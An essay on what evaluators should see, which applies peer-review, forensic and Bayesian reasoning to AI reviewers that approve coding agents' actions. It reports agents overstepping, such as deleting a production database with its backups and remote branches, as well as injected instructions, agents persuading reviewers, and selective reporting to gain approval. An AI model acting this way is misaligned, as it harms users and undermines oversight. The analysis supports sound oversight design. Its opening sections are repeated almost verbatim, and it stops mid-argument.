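# How much an evaluator should see: blinding against context, in human review and AI review

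## What an evaluator can be told about the work it judges

In peer review, forensic checking and code review, somebody makes a piece of work and somebody else judges it before others rely on it. The maker is the *proposer* and the judge is the *evaluator*, and either may now be an AI system. Whoever sets up the review must decide what the evaluator sees besides the work, such as the proposer's name, the proposer's reasons for thinking the work is right, or the opinion of someone who saw it earlier. *Blinding* means deliberately withholding some of this information. A blinded evaluator can't defer to a famous name or a confident explanation it hasn't seen, but it may also lack information it needs to check the work.

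Suppose a user asks an AI coding agent to delete the unused fields from a company's customer database. The agent proposes deleting one column, `fax_number`, and a second AI must approve or reject the command before it runs.

Companies already run reviews like this. At OpenAI, a separate model decides whether an agent's action should run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main agent's job is to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether to allow the action. Agents do make mistakes with databases. One entry in Anthropic's internal log of such mistakes, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, concerns an agent that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production system.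 On 24 April 2026, according to the founder Jer Crane, whose account appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted his company's entire production database, including backups, with a single call to the cloud provider.

Deleting one column is a smaller matter, but it takes only one line and is hard to undo. GitLab's *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, a guide for the developers of that code-hosting platform, spreads the work over three releases. Developers first make the application ignore the column and remove every reference to it, then delete the column in the next release, and remove the instruction to ignore it in the release after that. The steps are separated because running programs load a copy of the table's structure when they start and keep relying on that copy after the column is gone. A database view (a saved query that other programs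 read as if it were a table) may also depend on the column. GitLab's sample code for reversing the deletion adds back an empty column with the same name and type. An approver would therefore want to know whether any code or view still refers to `fax_number` and whether an earlier release already made the application ignore it, since the command itself doesn't show either.

The second AI could receive any of the following:

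- the change itself: `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN fax_number`
- the user's request: "Clear out the customer fields we no longer use"
- the test results: all tests pass
- the name of the model that wrote the change
- that model's explanation: "No code has read this column since March, so deleting it is safe"
- the model's record: forty earlier database changes, one of which the team had to reverse
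- an earlier reviewer's verdict: "Looks fine to me"

The change is the artifact (the thing under judgment), and the request and the test results are evidence about it. An evaluator needs the change. It also needs the request, to tell a deletion the user wanted from one the agent thought up, though a vague request can leave this unclear. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", after which the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Under Anthropic's rules, whatever the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. The phrase "the customer fields we no longer use" is vague in the same way, because the user never named the fax column.

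Test results are evidence only if somebody ran the tests. If the proposer wrote "all tests pass" and it isn't the output of a test run, it should be treated as part of the proposer's explanation.

Even real evidence can be risky to show an evaluator. The AI reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the outputs that come back when the agent opens a file or runs a command, because an attacker can plant instructions there. Anthropic accepts that this leaves the reviewer unable to check some things. If the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent found the identifier in a query or made it up. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer in its coding agent, Codex, which has much the same job, typically also gets the relevant command outputs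 and the progress updates that the agent shows the user. It can run read-only checks of its own, though it rarely does. Both companies withhold the agent's private reasoning from the reviewer.

### Identity, reasoning and history

Identity is which person or model produced the work. (*Provenance* is broader and covers where any piece of work or information comes from.) Knowing the identity can help an evaluator decide where to look. If a team has noticed that a certain model tends to forget about database views, an evaluator that knows this model wrote the change will search the views first. But an evaluator may also rely on identity instead of searching. If it recognizes the strongest model on the market, it may approve the deletion of the fax column for that reason, even though the author's identity doesn't affect whether a program still reads the column.

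Reasoning comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. A *rationale* is the explanation a proposer addresses to other people. A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes before or between its answers and actions, and users often never see it. The explanation in the fax example is a rationale. It is useful because the evaluator can check the claim that "no code has read this column since March" by searching the code. But the sentence continues "so deleting it is safe", and an evaluator in a hurry may accept that too. The column could still feed a database view or a yearly report. Anthropic strips the agent's prose from its reviewer's input for this reason, because the agent might write "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" and persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision.

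The boundary between an author's reasoning and the work itself depends on the kind of work. A mathematical proof is an argument, so a referee has to see the argument to judge it. An editor could still hide a covering letter in which the author explains why the hard step is routine.

History covers the proposer's track record and any *prior verdict*, an earlier reviewer's judgment of the same work. A track record of forty changes with one reversal helps an evaluator decide how much effort to spend, and if the reversed change was also a column deletion, it suggests what to look for. But the record can also tempt the evaluator to skim the new request, even though thirty-nine uneventful changes to other tables don't bear on whether the billing program needs fax numbers.

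A prior verdict helps when it contains a finding. "The billing program reads this column every night" is something the present evaluator might have missed and can now confirm. "Looks fine to me" gives it nothing to confirm, and if the evaluator goes along with that remark, the company has two approvals on file but at most one inspection. Some earlier verdicts do carry authority, though. In Codex, a user can overrule the AI reviewer's refusal of one specific action. The action then goes back to the reviewer, which sees the override as context and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that sort of denial. The override shows that the user wants the action, but not that the action is harmless.

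"Looks fine to me" is close to what experimenters call a *cue*, a label or remark that accompanies the work but isn't itself evidence of its quality. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) use cues that have no bearing on the correct verdict, so any change in the judge's decision must come from the cue. They point out that AI judges in ordinary use rarely see the work alone. The prompt may already contain a note from a human reviewer, a label from a cheaper first-pass screen, or a list of criteria that anticipates a particular failure. Outside the laboratory, such a note usually carries some information, since its writer may well have looked at the work, and this makes it harder to know how much weight to give it.

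Scholarly publishing has the best-established vocabulary for withholding information, most of it about identity. In *single-blind* review the reviewer knows who the author is, but the author doesn't know who the reviewer is. In *double-blind* review neither knows who the other is. *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO) in the United States, replaces "blind" with "anonymized" and makes clear, as the older terms don't, that the deciding editor still sees both names under double anonymized review. Only triple anonymized review hides them from the editor as well. A 2020 article that Boston College quotes in *Standards Established for Peer-Review Terminology* concluded that "double-blind" has "no standard or widely accepted definition", so it is safer to state who is blind to what.

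NISO also has a separate category for whom the reviewer interacts with before making a recommendation. Some journals let reviewers communicate only with the editor, and others let them read one another's reports or correspond with the author. A journal can therefore hide every name and still show a reviewer what the other reviewers concluded. Similarly, a designer could delete the model's name from the fax-column reviewer's input but leave in the explanation and the earlier verdict.

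### Relevant to which question

Whether a fact helps or distorts an evaluation depends on what the evaluator has to decide. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a statement by an advisory body to the US Department of Justice, considers an examiner who must say whether a fingerprint from a crime scene came from a particular suspect. A confession is a good reason to think the print is the suspect's, but the Commission classes it as irrelevant to the examiner's task because drawing that inference doesn't involve examining the print or require skill in comparing prints. The kind of surface the print came from is relevant, since a curved surface can distort a print and explain a mismatch.

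The Commission also gives a formal version. Let P be the proposition the examiner has to assess, NP its denial, and E the physical evidence. Information is *task-relevant* if it could help the examiner estimate p(E|P), the probability of seeing that evidence if P is true, or p(E|NP), the probability of seeing it if P is false.

The same test of task-relevance applies to the fax column. The claim is that nothing uses the column any more, and the evidence is that all tests pass. Suppose the tests would pass for 95 in 100 harmless deletions and for 19 in 100 harmful ones. A pass is then five times as probable if the deletion is harmless, so it is decent evidence for the claim. If the evaluator learns that no test touches the customer table, the estimate for harmful deletions rises to 95 in 100 as well. The pass is then no evidence that the deletion is harmless, so the fact about the tests is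 task-relevant.

The proposer's name is usually irrelevant by this standard. But if the proposer also wrote the tests, and often writes tests that can't fail, its record changes the figure of 19, so the formula itself makes the proposer's identity and history relevant. This seems to me the main complication in applying the forensic rule to AI agents, which often produce both the work and the evidence for it.

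## What an evaluator can be told about the work it judges

In peer review, forensic checking and code review, a *proposer* produces a piece of work and an *evaluator* judges it before others rely on it. Either one may now be an AI system. Whoever sets up the review has to decide what the evaluator will see besides the work, such as the proposer's name, the proposer's reasons for thinking the work is right, or an earlier reviewer's opinion. *Blinding* means deliberately withholding some of this information. A blinded evaluator can't defer to a famous name or a confident explanation it hasn't seen, but it may also lack something it needs to check the work.

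Suppose a user asks an AI coding agent to remove unused fields from a company's customer database. The agent proposes to delete one column, `fax_number`. A second AI must approve or reject the command before it runs.

Companies already run reviews like this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI gives the decision to a separate model. The main agent has to finish the user's task, so it is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Agents do make mistakes with databases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log in which an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production system. According to the founder Jer Crane, whose account appears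 in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted his company's entire production database and its backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to the cloud provider.

Deleting one column is a smaller matter, but it takes one line and is hard to undo. *Avoiding downtime in migrations*, GitLab's guide for developers of its code-hosting platform, spreads the deletion over three releases. Developers first make the application ignore the column and remove every reference to it, then delete the column in the next release, and remove the instruction to ignore it in the third. The delay is needed because running programs load a copy of the table's structure when they start and keep expecting the column to exist. A database view (a saved query that other programs read as if it were a table) may also depend on the column. GitLab's sample code for reversing the deletion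 adds back a column with the same name and type, but without the data. An approver would therefore like to know whether any code or view still refers to `fax_number` and whether an earlier release has already made the application ignore it, neither of which the one-line command shows.

The second AI could receive any of the following:

- the change itself: `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN fax_number`
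- the user's request: "Clear out the customer fields we no longer use"
- the test results: all tests pass
- the name of the model that wrote the change
- that model's explanation: "No code has read this column since March, so deleting it is safe"
- the model's record: forty earlier database changes, one of which the team had to reverse
- an earlier reviewer's verdict: "Looks fine to me"

The change is the artifact (the thing under judgment), and the request and the test results are evidence about it. An evaluator needs the change, and it needs the request to tell a deletion the user wanted from one the agent thought up. Even then, the request can be too vague to settle the question. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", after which the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Under Anthropic's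 rules, whatever the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "The customer fields we no longer use" is vague in the same way, because the user never named the fax column.

Test results are evidence only if they come from a test run. If the proposer only states that "all tests pass," that statement belongs with the proposer's explanation.

Even real evidence can be risky to show an evaluator. The AI reviewer in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the contents of files the agent opens or the output of its commands, since an attacker can plant instructions there. Anthropic accepts that if the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the identifier in a query or made it up. By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation,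 the reviewer in its coding agent, Codex, typically also gets the relevant command outputs and the progress updates shown to the user. It can run read-only checks of its own, though it rarely does. Both companies withhold the agent's private reasoning from the reviewer.

### Identity, reasoning and history

Identity is which person or model produced the work. (*Provenance* is broader and covers where any piece of work or information comes from.) Knowing the identity can help an evaluator decide where to look. If a team has noticed that a certain model tends to forget about database views, an evaluator that knows this model wrote the change will search the views first. But an evaluator may also rely on the name instead of searching. If it recognizes the strongest model on the market, it may approve the deletion of the fax column without checking whether a program still reads that column, even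 though the answer doesn't depend on who proposed the deletion.

Two kinds of reasoning are easy to confuse. A *rationale* is the explanation a proposer gives to other people, while a *chain of thought* is the text a model writes before or between its answers and actions, which users often never see. The explanation in the fax example is a rationale. It is useful because the evaluator can check the claim "no code has read this column since March" by searching the code. But it continues "so deleting it is safe", and an evaluator in a hurry may accept that conclusion along with the fact, even though the column could still feed a database view or a report that somebody runs by hand once a year. Anthropic strips the agent's prose from its reviewer's input for this reason. The agent might write "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" and persuade the reviewer to make a bad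 decision.

The line between the reasoning and the artifact varies. In a mathematical proof the argument is the work, so nobody could referee it with the argument removed. An editor could still hide a covering letter in which the author argues that the hard step is routine.

History covers the proposer's track record and any *prior verdict*, meaning an earlier reviewer's judgment of the same work. A record of forty changes with one reversal helps an evaluator decide how much effort to spend, and if the reversed change was also a column deletion, it suggests what to look for. The same record can also tempt an evaluator to skim the forty-first change, even though thirty-nine uneventful changes to other tables don't bear on whether the billing program needs fax numbers.

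An earlier verdict helps an evaluator when it contains a finding. "The billing program reads this column every night" is something the evaluator might have missed and can now confirm. "Looks fine to me" contains nothing to confirm, and if the evaluator goes along with it, the company has two approvals on file and at most one inspection. Some earlier verdicts do carry authority, though. In Codex, a user can overrule the AI reviewer's refusal of one exact action. The reviewer then considers the action again with the override as part of the context, and it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. The override shows that the user wants the action, but it doesn't show that the action is harmless.

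A remark like "Looks fine to me" is close to what experimenters call a *cue*, which is a label or comment that accompanies the work but isn't itself evidence of its quality. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) use cues that have no bearing on the correct verdict, so that they can trace any change in the judge's decision to the cue. They point out that AI judges in ordinary use rarely see work without such additions. The prompt may already contain a note from a human reviewer, a label from a cheaper first-pass screen, or a list of criteria written with a particular failure in mind. Outside the laboratory, a reviewer's note usually carries some information, since the person who wrote it may well have looked at the work, and this makes it harder to know how much weight to give it.

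Scholarly publishing has standard terms for withholding information, mostly about identity. In *single-blind* review, the reviewer knows who the author is but the author doesn't know who the reviewer is. In *double-blind* review, neither knows the other. The US National Information Standards Organization's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023) replaces "blind" with "anonymized" and specifies that the deciding editor still sees both names under double anonymized review, which the older terms left unclear. Only triple anonymized review also hides the names from the editor. A 2020 article that Boston College quotes in *Standards Established for Peer-Review Terminology* concluded that "double-blind" has "no standard or widely accepted definition", so it is safer to state which information is withheld from whom.

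NISO also separately classifies whom a reviewer interacts with before making a recommendation. Some journals let reviewers communicate only with the editor, and others let them read one another's reports or correspond with the author. A journal can therefore hide every name and still show a reviewer what the other reviewers concluded. Similarly, the designer of the fax-column review could delete the model's name from the input but leave in the explanation and the earlier verdict.

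### Relevant to which question

Whether an evaluator should be told a fact depends on what the evaluator has to decide. The National Commission on Forensic Science, an advisory body to the US Department of Justice, gives an example in its statement *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*. An examiner must decide whether a fingerprint from a crime scene came from a particular suspect. A confession by the suspect is a good reason to think the print is his, but the Commission considers it irrelevant to the examiner's task because drawing that inference doesn't involve examining the print or require skill in comparing prints. The kind of surface the print came from is relevant, since a curved surface can distort a print and explain a mismatch.

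The Commission also defines task-relevance formally. Let P be the proposition the examiner has to assess, NP the alternative, and E the features of the physical evidence. Information is *task-relevant* if it could help the examiner estimate the probability of E if P is true, p(E|P), or if NP is true, p(E|NP).

The same test works on the fax column. Let P be "nothing uses the column any more" and let E be "all tests pass". Suppose the tests would pass for 95 in 100 harmless deletions and for 19 in 100 harmful ones. A pass is then five times as probable if the deletion is harmless, so it is decent evidence for P. Now suppose the evaluator learns that no test touches the customer table. This means harmful deletions would pass as often as harmless ones, so a pass is no evidence for P. The fact about the tests is therefore task-relevant.

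The proposer's name is usually irrelevant by this standard. But if the proposer also wrote the tests, and has a habit of writing tests that can't fail, then its record changes the figure of 19, and its identity and history become relevant under the formula itself. This makes the forensic rule harder to apply to AI agents, which often produce both the work and the evidence for it.

Which information is relevant depends on the question the evaluator has to answer. Suppose a mathematician has had to withdraw two earlier proofs. The withdrawals are highly relevant to a hiring committee deciding whether the author is reliable. They are irrelevant to a referee deciding whether a new proof is correct, because each step either follows from the ones before it or doesn't. But if the referee has checked only sixty of the proof's eighty pages, the withdrawals help in judging how far to trust the remaining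 twenty. Likewise, the model's forty earlier changes would be the main evidence if the company were deciding whether to let that model propose database changes at all.

What an evaluator should be told can change during a single case. According to the Commission, witness statements help investigators decide what to collect at a crime scene and help again when somebody assesses the case as a whole, but they don't help an analyst compare samples, so some laboratories release information in stages. The Commission worries that people can't always tell when a fact has influenced them. An ideal judge, who gave each fact its proper weight, could hear everything at once.

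### Judges that read and judges that check

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores or compares pieces of work. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic version as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is the context the designer supplies, and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can use only x, C and what it learned in training. If it is given the command that deletes the fax column and a note that the tests pass, it can reason about column deletions in general but can't find out whether anything in the company's code reads that column.

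An *agentic judge* has tools. It can run the tests itself, search the code, query the database and list the views that mention `fax_number`. You et al. describe a loop in which the judge chooses a check, adds the result to what it knows and chooses again, until it stops and gives a verdict. Their definition is somewhat broader than the one based on tools, since it also includes a judge that reconsiders its view after seeing another judge's findings. It doesn't include asking several models for a score and counting the votes.

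An agentic judge loses less when the designer withholds the proposer's explanation, because it can check for itself whether any code has read the column since March. It is also harder to blind. Most software projects keep a log of changes that normally records who made each one, so a judge that can read the project's files can often find the author's name, and sometimes earlier reviewers' comments, even if somebody has carefully removed them from the prompt.

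Judges of either sort can be wrong in two directions, and a single accuracy figure tends to conceal which. Where the job is to catch bad work, the *false-positive rate* is the share of good items that the evaluator wrongly rejects, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of bad items that it wrongly passes. Anthropic uses the terms this way for its reviewer of agent actions. (An editor who thinks of acceptance as the positive result would swap them, so it pays to check which way a study counts.)

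Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed changes would do damage. An evaluator rejects 49 of the 980 harmless changes and approves 5 of the 20 damaging ones, so its false-positive rate is 5% and its false-negative rate is 25%. It judges 946 changes correctly, fewer than the 980 it would get right by approving everything. Of the 64 changes it rejects, 49 are harmless, because harmless changes are so much more common.

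Information about the proposer can push either rate up or down. Brown and colleagues name the two ways a misleading cue can spoil a verdict that would otherwise have been right: *severity*, when the cue turns a deserved pass into a fail, and *leniency*, when it turns a deserved fail into a pass. With the fax column, "Looks fine to me" could cause leniency, and a remark that this model is always breaking things could cause severity. Withholding both remarks removes both risks. But if the second remark included the date of the last breakage and the name of the view that failed, the evaluator would also lose the quickest way to find what it should check.

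## When withholding information can improve a judgment

If an evaluator could use every fact perfectly, hiding facts from it would not improve its judgments. An evaluator that sees the test results and the name of the model that proposed deleting the fax column could ignore the name and judge by the test results alone. It can therefore use any rule available to an evaluator that never saw the name, as well as rules that use the name, so its best rule is at least as good as the best rule that uses only the test results.

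This result is usually named after the statistician David Blackwell. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compared "experiments", meaning sources of information about an unknown fact. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) showed that his method agrees with an earlier one by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, and extended the proof to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* gives a formal definition, which considers every rule for turning an experiment's outcome into an action and the average loss from each rule in each possible state of the world. Experiment P is more informative than experiment Q if, for any decision, a decision-maker can achieve with P every pattern of losses that it can achieve with Q. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an equivalent condition, that somebody who has P's outcome could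 produce Q's by adding randomness to it.

The guarantee holds only on average, so a usually reliable source will still sometimes mislead even an ideal evaluator. It also requires the evaluator to weigh each fact correctly and to know how that fact reached the evaluator. It covers a single evaluator judging work that would have been the same whatever the evaluator saw. Real reviews can violate any of these conditions.

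### A cue that gets the wrong weight

The ideal evaluator revises its beliefs by Bayes' law, the rule of probability for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) studies whether Blackwell's guarantee holds for other updating rules. He considers rules that may distort the correct belief but always turn a given correct belief into the same final one. Among these, Bayes' law is the only rule under which more information never hurts and strictly more information always helps with at least one decision.

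One of Whitmeyer's examples can be adapted to approval decisions. Suppose 9 of 18 proposed changes are harmless. Approving a harmless change gains 20 points, approving a harmful one loses 30, and rejecting scores zero, so approving is worthwhile only when a change is more than 60% likely to be harmless. An evaluator with no other information rejects all 18 and scores zero. Suppose it then gets a scanner that flags two of the nine harmful changes and none of the harmless ones. Of the 16 unflagged changes, 9 are harmless, or 56%, so an ideal evaluator still rejects them. An evaluator that overreacts to the missing flag estimates a 62.5% chance that each is harmless and approves all 16. It gains 180 points and loses 210, for a net loss of 30, when it would have scored zero without the scanner.

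Underreaction causes a different kind of error. Whitmeyer's second example, in the same terms, has 24 changes, half of them harmless, and an evaluator that moves its belief only half as far as it should. A rough report identifies eight changes as certainly harmful and leaves 16, of which 12 are harmless. The correct probability that any one of those 16 is harmless is 75%. The evaluator's estimate reaches only 62.5%, which is still high enough for it to approve them, and it scores 120. A finer report splits the 16 into a group with seven harmless changes out of eight and a group with five out of eight. The evaluator's estimate is now 69% for the first group and 56% for the second. It therefore rejects the second group, although approving it would have gained 10 points, and the more informative report lowers its score to 110.

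Overreacting to information is more dangerous than underreacting to it. As Whitmeyer explains, an evaluator that underreacts in this way may do worse with more information than with less, but it never does worse than with none. For an evaluator that overreacts, there is always some decision in which information leaves it worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. Asking an overreacting evaluator whether the information helped won't reveal the problem, because its mistaken beliefs make the change of mind look like an improvement, and it will say in good faith that the information helped.

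### How wrong the weight has to be

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how badly an evaluator must misuse a track record before hiding the record becomes the better policy.

Let the quality of a piece of work be

quality = m + d + u

where m is the average for all work, d is the part that the proposer's track record predicts, and u is whatever else makes this piece better or worse than the average. A proposer with a good record has a positive d. Across proposers d averages zero and has variance T (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and u averages zero and has variance S. The evaluator doesn't see quality directly. It examines the work and gets an impression y, which is the quality plus noise of variance V. Assume that d, u and the noise are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The evaluator's score is its *mean squared error*,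 the average squared gap between its estimate and the true quality, so lower is better.

A blind evaluator knows only that quality varies around m with total variance T + S. Its best estimate lies a fraction (T + S)/(T + S + V) of the way from m to y, with mean squared error (T + S)V/(T + S + V).

An informed evaluator also knows d, so it starts at m + d. Only u remains uncertain, and the evaluator moves its estimate a fraction S/(S+V) of the way toward y. Its error is SV/(S+V), which is never larger than the blind evaluator's.

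If T = S = V = 1, the blind evaluator's error is 2/3 and the informed evaluator's is 1/2, so knowing the record removes a quarter of the error. Suppose the average is 5, and a proposer whose record is one point above average submits work that looks exactly average. The blind evaluator starts at 5 and moves two thirds of the way toward the work's apparent quality, which is also 5, so the estimate stays at 5. The informed evaluator starts at 6 and moves halfway toward 5, so the estimate is 5.5.

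Now let the evaluator multiply d by some number k. If k is 2, it treats a record one point above average as if it were two points above. It starts at 7, moves halfway toward 5 and says 6. In general its starting point is off by (k−1)d, and since it then moves partway toward its own impression, a fraction V/(S+V) of that mistake survives. The mistake is unrelated to the errors that the informed evaluator makes anyway, so its average square simply adds to them:

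extra error = (V/(S+V))² (k−1)² T

With all three variances at 1, the total error is 0.5 + 0.25(k−1)². This exceeds the blind evaluator's 0.667 only when k is above about 1.82 or below about 0.18. An evaluator that gives the record one and a half times its proper weight has an error of 0.5625, which is still lower than the blind evaluator's.

Setting the two errors equal gives the break-even points for other variances, (k−1)² = (S+V)/(T+S+V). The right-hand side is less than 1 whenever records predict anything, so an evaluator that gives the record at least twice its proper weight always does worse than a blind one. The more records predict, the closer the break-even point is to the correct weight. With T = 8 and the other variances at 1, the blind evaluator does better once k passes 1.45, because it can tell a good deal about the proposer from the work itself.

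Blinding is also better when k is zero, meaning that the evaluator who sees the record gives it no weight. This evaluator treats every proposer as exactly average, and because it thinks it knows the record's contribution, it moves only halfway toward its own impression of the work. The blind evaluator knows that proposers differ, so it moves two thirds of the way. Ignoring a fact in Blackwell's sense means using the rule for someone who never had it, and an evaluator told to disregard the record may not manage that. Whitmeyer's underreacting evaluator also does worse with more information than with less, but it discounts everything it learns, while this one discounts only the record.

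How much the record helps or harms depends on how well the evaluator can examine the work. If V is 0.1, the blind error is 0.095, the informed error is 0.091, and the error of an evaluator that doubles the record's weight is 0.099. If V is 10, the figures are 1.67, 0.91 and 1.74. A judge that can search the code for `fax_number` therefore gains or loses little from seeing the proposer's record, whereas a judge that can only read the one-line command can gain or lose much more.

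Suppose instead that the cue has no connection with quality, like the typeface of a report. Quality is now m + u, and the best estimate without the cue has an error of SV/(S+V), or 0.5 when both variances are 1. If an evaluator treats the cue as a track record and gives it weight k, the extra error is (V/(S+V))² k² T, where T is now the variance of the meaningless cue. With T also equal to 1, the total error is 0.5 + 0.25k², so any nonzero weight makes the estimate worse. The weight that was right for a real record, k = 1, raises the error by half, from 0.5 to 0.75.

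| Weight given to the cue (k) | Error if the cue is a real track record | Error if the cue is unrelated to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cue hidden | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.5625 | 1.0625 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Finding the value of k for actual reviewers takes experiments on prestige and similar cues, because the formula doesn't supply it. One field comparison of conference review, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, concluded that the preferences of reviewers who knew the authors' characteristics weren't based on well-calibrated beliefs, which suggests that some reviewers are well away from k = 1.

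The model doesn't include fairness. Suppose two proposers submit work of identical quality, but one has a record a point above average and the other a point below. With all variances at 1, the correctly informed evaluator will on average rate the first proposer's work a point higher. This minimizes error over many cases, but it treats equal work unequally, and an editor might prefer a blind evaluator for that reason alone, despite the larger error.

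It also leaves out the accuracy lost when blinding prevents checks, because V is the same whether or not the evaluator sees the record. A record that shows where to look makes the evaluator's impression of the work more accurate. If seeing the record cut V from 1 to 0.5, the informed error would be 0.333, and doubling the record's weight would raise it only to 0.444. Blinding would give a lower error only if k exceeded about 2.73.

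Third, the model omits strategic behavior by the proposer. The track record in the model is a fact about the past that nobody can adjust, but a sentence like "No code has read this column since March, so deleting it is safe" is written by a proposer who wants approval.

### Information chosen to persuade

Suppose the fax column is as likely to be in use as not. If it is in use, a search of any one part of the company's code will find that use half the time. If it isn't, every search will come up empty. One empty search is therefore twice as likely if the column is unused, so it should raise the evaluator's belief that the column is unused from 50% to 67%.

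But suppose the proposer searches five parts of the code and reports only a search that found nothing. If the column is in use, and each search independently has a 50% chance of finding nothing, the proposer will have at least one empty search to report in 31 cases out of 32. The report is then almost as likely when the column is in use as when it isn't, so it should move the evaluator only from 50% to about 51%. An evaluator that takes the report at face value and approves anything above 60% will approve the deletion on practically no evidence. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since an agent that stops searching as soon as it has something reassuring to report produces the same result.

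An evaluator that knew about this habit would lose nothing by reading the sentence. Blackwell's guarantee would still hold, because the evaluator would know how the information was selected and could discount it accordingly. An evaluator that doesn't know how many searches the proposer ran could be misled. Hiding the sentence would prevent that, but a complete log of the searches would be more useful. If all five searches came up empty, the evidence favors an unused column by 32 to 1, and the evaluator should be 97% confident that the column is unused. Withholding a report to guard against selective reporting therefore makes sense when nobody can produce a trustworthy log, or when the evaluator wouldn't read it properly.

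Overreacting to information makes this problem worse. Whitmeyer cites his work with von Beringe, which found that a hostile party who controls the information can always exploit an evaluator that overreacts to it, but never one that underreacts. This is a reason to build a reviewer that errs toward skepticism about whatever the proposer supplies. How far explanations sway real reviewers has to be measured in experiments.

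### Verdicts that count the same evidence twice

An earlier reviewer's opinion can mislead the next reviewer even when it is honest and correct, because both often see the same evidence. In the earlier example, a pass on the tests was five times as probable for a harmless deletion as for a harmful one. A reviewer that starts from even odds and sees the pass should be 83% confident that the deletion is harmless, and it writes "probably harmless". A second reviewer sees both the pass and that verdict. If it treats the verdict as a separate finding of equal strength, it multiplies five by five and gets odds of 25 to 1, or 96% confidence, though nobody has run another test. If the company's rule is to approve at 95%, the deletion is approved only because the same evidence was counted twice.

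This is again a mistake in weighting, and an ideal evaluator who knew what the earlier reviewer had looked at wouldn't make it. But showing verdicts can damage a group's decision even if every member reasons correctly. Suppose Ana and Ben each examine a piece of work and get an impression with independent noise of variance 1, and neither has any other information. If they report separately, the company can average their ratings, with an error variance of 0.5. If Ben instead sees Ana's rating before giving his own, he sensibly averages her impression with his. When the company then averages the two ratings, Ana's impression counts for three quarters of the result and Ben's for one quarter, and the error variance rises to 0.625.

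Ben's own rating improved, from an error variance of 1 to 0.5, consistent with Blackwell's result. The harm comes from the company averaging the ratings as if they were independent. If it had used Ben's rating alone, it would have lost nothing by showing him Ana's. So whether to hide a prior verdict depends partly on how the next one will be used. A reviewer who makes the final decision can benefit from seeing what others found, whereas a reviewer whose opinion goes into a vote or an average should usually record it before seeing theirs.

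Hiding reviewers' verdicts from each other doesn't make their evidence independent, though. Two reviewers who read the same test results will both be wrong if the tests are bad. A manager who counts their approvals as separate evidence makes the same mistake as the reviewer who multiplied five by five.

### Standards that change with the proposer

The remaining failure can occur even if nobody makes a mistake. Authors may decide how hard to work based on how they expect the evaluator to treat them, so the evaluator's information can affect the work itself, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed.

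*Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011, *Review of Economic Studies*) models an agent of high or low ability who puts effort into a project. An evaluator receives a subjective signal of the project's quality, such as a referee's impression of a paper, and decides whether to accept the project. She can't commit to an acceptance standard in advance, but she can commit to either informed review, where she observes the agent's ability, or blind review, where she doesn't.

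An ideal standard would select good projects and give agents a reason to work. Under informed review, the evaluator sees the project only after the agent has done the work, so she no longer has a reason to consider incentives for effort. She uses the agent's ability to interpret her signal, as a Bayesian should, and gives a decent-looking project from an able agent the benefit of the doubt. Taylor and Yildirim find that the resulting standard is too strict for low-ability agents and too lenient for high-ability agents, compared with the ideal. Blind review holds everyone to the same standard, which often provides better incentives but ignores information that would help to select projects.

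*Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (2025) offers a separate model that helps explain why strict and lenient standards both discourage effort. An author who puts in effort a produces a high-quality paper with probability 1 − e^(−a). The benefit of a little more effort is the increase in that probability multiplied by the gap between the acceptance rates for good and weak papers. If weak papers were always accepted, the gap would be zero and no author would make any effort.

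An example with invented figures shows how this applies to blinding. Suppose referees' impressions are equally accurate for all authors, and a common standard accepts 80% of good papers and 20% of weak ones. A lenient standard for famous authors might accept 99% of good papers and 75% of weak ones, and a harsh standard for unknown authors might accept 25% and 1%. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and weak papers is 60 percentage points under the common standard and 24 under each of the others. If acceptance is worth ten units of effort to an author, the author stops working when the remaining chance of a weak paper, multiplied by the gap, falls to 0.1. Under the common standard, 83% of papers turn out good. Under the other two, about 58% do, because a famous author would probably be accepted even with a weak paper and an unknown author would probably be rejected even with a good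 one.

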